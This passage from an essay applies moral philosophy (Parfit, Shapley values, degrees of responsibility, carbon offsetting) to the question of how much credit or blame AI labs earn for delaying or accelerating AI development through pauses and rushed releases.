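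People's judgements seem to follow something like this measure. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure was better than a simple but-for model at predicting how participants assigned responsibility.

Chockler and Halpern define *blame* as the responsibility a party should expect to have, given what it knows before acting. Suppose A thinks B is 50% likely to hurry. If A hurries, its responsibility for an early arrival will be 1 if B waits and 1/2 if B hurries, an average of 3/4. If A waits, its responsibility for a delay will be 1 if B waits and 0 if B hurries, an average of 1/2.

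Before B's choice is known, the but-for test gives equal results for waiting and hurrying. If B waits, A's choice decides whether the capability comes today or in 60 days, and if B hurries, A's choice changes nothing. A therefore expects its choice to shift the date by 30 days, whether it waits or hurries. The imbalance appears only once we know what B did. So the but-for test is a reasonable guide for a lab deciding what to do, but a poor way to add up what several labs have done.

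### What the labs do together

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote about such cases twice and changed his mind. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. On this view, if a faster arrival is harmful, A and B both act wrongly when they hurry, and neither is excused by the fact that the other is hurrying too.

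Parfit also rejected the "share-of-the-total" view, which gives each participant a fraction of the result, much as the Shapley value does. Suppose A could abandon the joint wait for something that would delay the capability by 40 days. If A compares this with its 30-day share of the joint wait, it will switch, and the total delay will fall from 60 days to 40.

*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* defends Parfit on this point and argues that credits can acceptably add up to more than the total. If a debater wins the votes of two judges out of three, the win depends on the debater and on each of those two judges, so three people are each fully responsible for one victory.

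Trying to maximize but-for credit can also lead to worse results. *Shapley values* gives an example in which twenty people could each be indispensable to one project worth 100 units, or each run a separate project worth 10. Each person would get 100 units of but-for credit for the joint project and only 10 for a separate one, but the separate projects are worth 200 in total. I would therefore use the Shapley value to assign credit for past results, and compare the results of each available plan when deciding what to do.

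Four years later, Parfit withdrew the appeal to sets of acts in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft. He considers two men who shoot the same victim at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed. He concludes that they harmed the victim together but neither did so individually, because the victim would have died anyway. Whether each deserves blame depends on what he intended and had reason to believe.

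If A hurries without knowing B's plans, it has reason to think it is bringing the capability forward by 60 days. On Parfit's later view, it is as blameworthy as if B had not existed. If A is certain that B will hurry, its own release makes no difference, and we have to consider its motive and anything it did earlier to influence B. If Anthropic's racing induces other companies to race, as Mowshowitz argues, Anthropic can't fully excuse its speed by citing theirs, because it is partly responsible for how fast they move.

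Parfit calls a situation a "Flat Valley" if nobody can improve it alone but nobody does any harm by trying. Labs A and B would be in a Flat Valley if neither lost anything by waiting, and each should then wait as long as there is any chance that the other will. But a lab that waits alone loses customers without delaying anyone. Parfit notes that even a small loss of this kind creates a coordination problem, in which each lab needs to know what the other will do.

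Other philosophers dispute both of Parfit's positions, though their objections don't change how far the date moved. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports Eggleston's objection that Parfit's 1984 argument makes mere participation matter morally, and so conflicts with Parfit's own reasons for rejecting the share-of-the-total view. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also disagrees with the 1984 argument and holds that intentions decide whether such acts are wrong.

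OpenAI and Anthropic may have jointly caused a delay in 2026. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, thinks safety problems slowed OpenAI that autumn by about as much as a six-week training delay slowed Anthropic. The slowdowns didn't have to overlap or be coordinated to have a joint effect, since each pushes back that company's own date.

### Subtracting a pause from an earlier acceleration

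Suppose labs A and B speed up one capability by 60 days and later delay another by 60. The table gives each lab's balance in days. For the degree of responsibility, each lab's responsibility is multiplied by 60.

| Rule | Credit for waiting | Blame for hurrying | Each lab's balance | Both labs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| But-for test | 60 | 0 | +60 | +120 |
| Degree of responsibility | 60 | 30 | +30 | +60 |
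| Shapley value | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

The two shifts cancel out, but under the but-for test each lab can claim to have slowed AI by 60 days. A hostile critic could get the opposite result by counting only actions that were sufficient on their own. The critic would blame each lab for 60 days of acceleration, because either early release was enough to cause it, and would give neither lab credit for waiting, because one lab's wait would not have worked alone. Each lab's balance would then be −60 days.

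Even with a fair tally of how much a company has delayed and accelerated AI, it isn't obvious that the company may subtract one from the other. Philosophers discuss the same question about carbon emissions. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) quotes John Broome's argument that if you remove a unit of greenhouse gas for every unit you emit, you add nothing on balance, so your emissions do no harm. Removing different molecules from the ones you emitted makes no difference to the climate.

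A pause can cancel an earlier acceleration only for capabilities that arrive after the pause. Suppose a company released a chatbot in April 2023 instead of June, which made all later AI arrive two months earlier. In 2026 the company pauses, causing a lasting two-month delay. Superintelligence then arrives when it would have without either decision, so someone who cares only about that date can call the company neutral. But the chatbot still came two months early, and the pause can't undo any harm it caused in the meantime.

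The pause also doesn't help the people the early chatbot hurt. Stefánsson, in *Should I offset or should I do more good?*, suggests that we might have a special reason to offset our emissions if doing so benefited their victims. Otherwise, offsetting is a very ineffective way to do good. He estimates that offsetting a lifetime's emissions adds at most seven years of life in total, while the same money given to a malaria charity would be expected to save at least one child. A company that wants to compensate for speeding up AI might similarly do more good by paying for safety research than by pausing.

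In *Can we offset immorality?* (2016), Askell anticipates the objection that anyone who can offset a bad act could also do the good act without the bad one. A company that was able to pause in 2026 could have done so without first accelerating AI in 2023. The pause improves the overall outcome, but the company still passed up a better option.

The seriousness of the wrong may matter too. *Axiology, Morality, Law* (2017) agrees with Askell that people can offset carbon emissions but not the nuclear bombing of a city. On this view, if speeding up AI gravely endangers the public, a later pause wouldn't make it acceptable. An abstract for the University of Oxford's *Moral Philosophy Seminar* (2022) defends the more permissive view that past or future efforts can justify some harms, though it allows that they may not justify breaking a duty owed to a particular person, such as a promise to a customer.

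*Moral Indulgences* (Chan and Crummett 2019) examines people who do something wrong and then offset it with a greater good that goes beyond their duty. By that definition, a company can't offset anything with a pause it was already obliged to make. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 may be such a pause, since the company arguably had to stop and fix its security problem.

Anthropic's own defence rests mainly on a comparison with a world without the company, rather than on offsetting. Amodei argues that Anthropic can reduce the overall risk from AI relative to that world, partly because a leading company can pull others towards safer practices. On this argument, acceleration is a downside of gaining influence, so we have to judge the strategy as a whole. But Amodei also says that a company that isn't in the lead can have some of this influence, though less powerfully, so Anthropic might have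 had much of the benefit while speeding up AI less.

### Keeping a consistent account

We can compare delay with acceleration only if we measure both to the same milestone and for the same group of people. Lifland estimates that a 14-day waiting period for every new model delays the automation of AI research by about two weeks, while Gould and Bostock put the delay to superintelligence at 37 days. A company could make itself look better by quoting the 37-day delay while measuring its acceleration only to the automation of research.

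Delay and acceleration also need to be measured from the same baseline date. Suppose a company brings a capability forward from December to June, then pauses and delivers it in July. It has delayed the capability by a month compared with the June schedule, but sped it up by five months compared with the original one. Starting the count in June gives the company credit for undoing part of its own acceleration. A critic can also skew the count by starting at the company's founding and stopping just before the pause.

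Estimates of acceleration and delay are both uncertain, so a company and its critics can each choose the ends of the ranges that suit them. Suppose a company probably sped AI up by three months, with a range of one to five, and slowed it by 0.3 months, with a range of 0.1 to one. The best guess is a net acceleration of 2.7 months. The company can claim to have had no net effect by combining the lowest acceleration with the highest delay, and a critic can claim a net acceleration of 4.9 months by doing the opposite. If both estimates depend on how much new models speed up research, they will probably both be too high or both be too low, and the plausible range for net acceleration is about 0.9 to 4 months.

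Estimates of both delay and acceleration have to account for how labs adapt. If delays simply add up, it would take 14 to 21 training delays like Anthropic's, at Lifland's two or three days each, to cancel a net acceleration of six weeks. A lab that rushes out a model may take staff and chips from the next one and so delay it, but it may also make rivals hurry, which adds to the acceleration.

A company breaks these rules if it claims credit for the full length of a pause but excuses its earlier acceleration by saying that rivals would soon have made the same advances. If rivals were equally close behind when it paused, it would lose most of that credit unless they paused too.

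Amodei's essays can be used to support both claims. In September he wrote that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In November he called the six-week delay "very substantial". He meant that it hurt Anthropic's position in the race, not that it slowed AI by six weeks, but a defender of the company could easily confuse the two.

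A company can also change its share by changing who counts as a party. Suppose A says that its board and its research division both had to agree to wait. The joint wait then has three necessary parties, each credited with 20 days, so A's credit rises from 30 days to 40. If A says that the two also both had to agree to hurry, its blame for the double rush falls from 30 days to 20. These claims contradict each other, because if waiting required both to agree, either could have forced an early release. A's blame should then also be 40 days.

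Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that applies to everyone could protect the leader's position. That's a good reason not to let companies calculate for themselves how many days of delay a pause produces, though it doesn't change the number.

Outsiders would need a record, made before any pause, of when each lab planned to train and release its models. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators who have roughly the same access as employees and could keep such a record. Without one, lab A can say it was ready to release today even if it needed another 60 days to fix its model. In that case, lab A delayed nothing by waiting, and lab B deserves credit for all 60 days.
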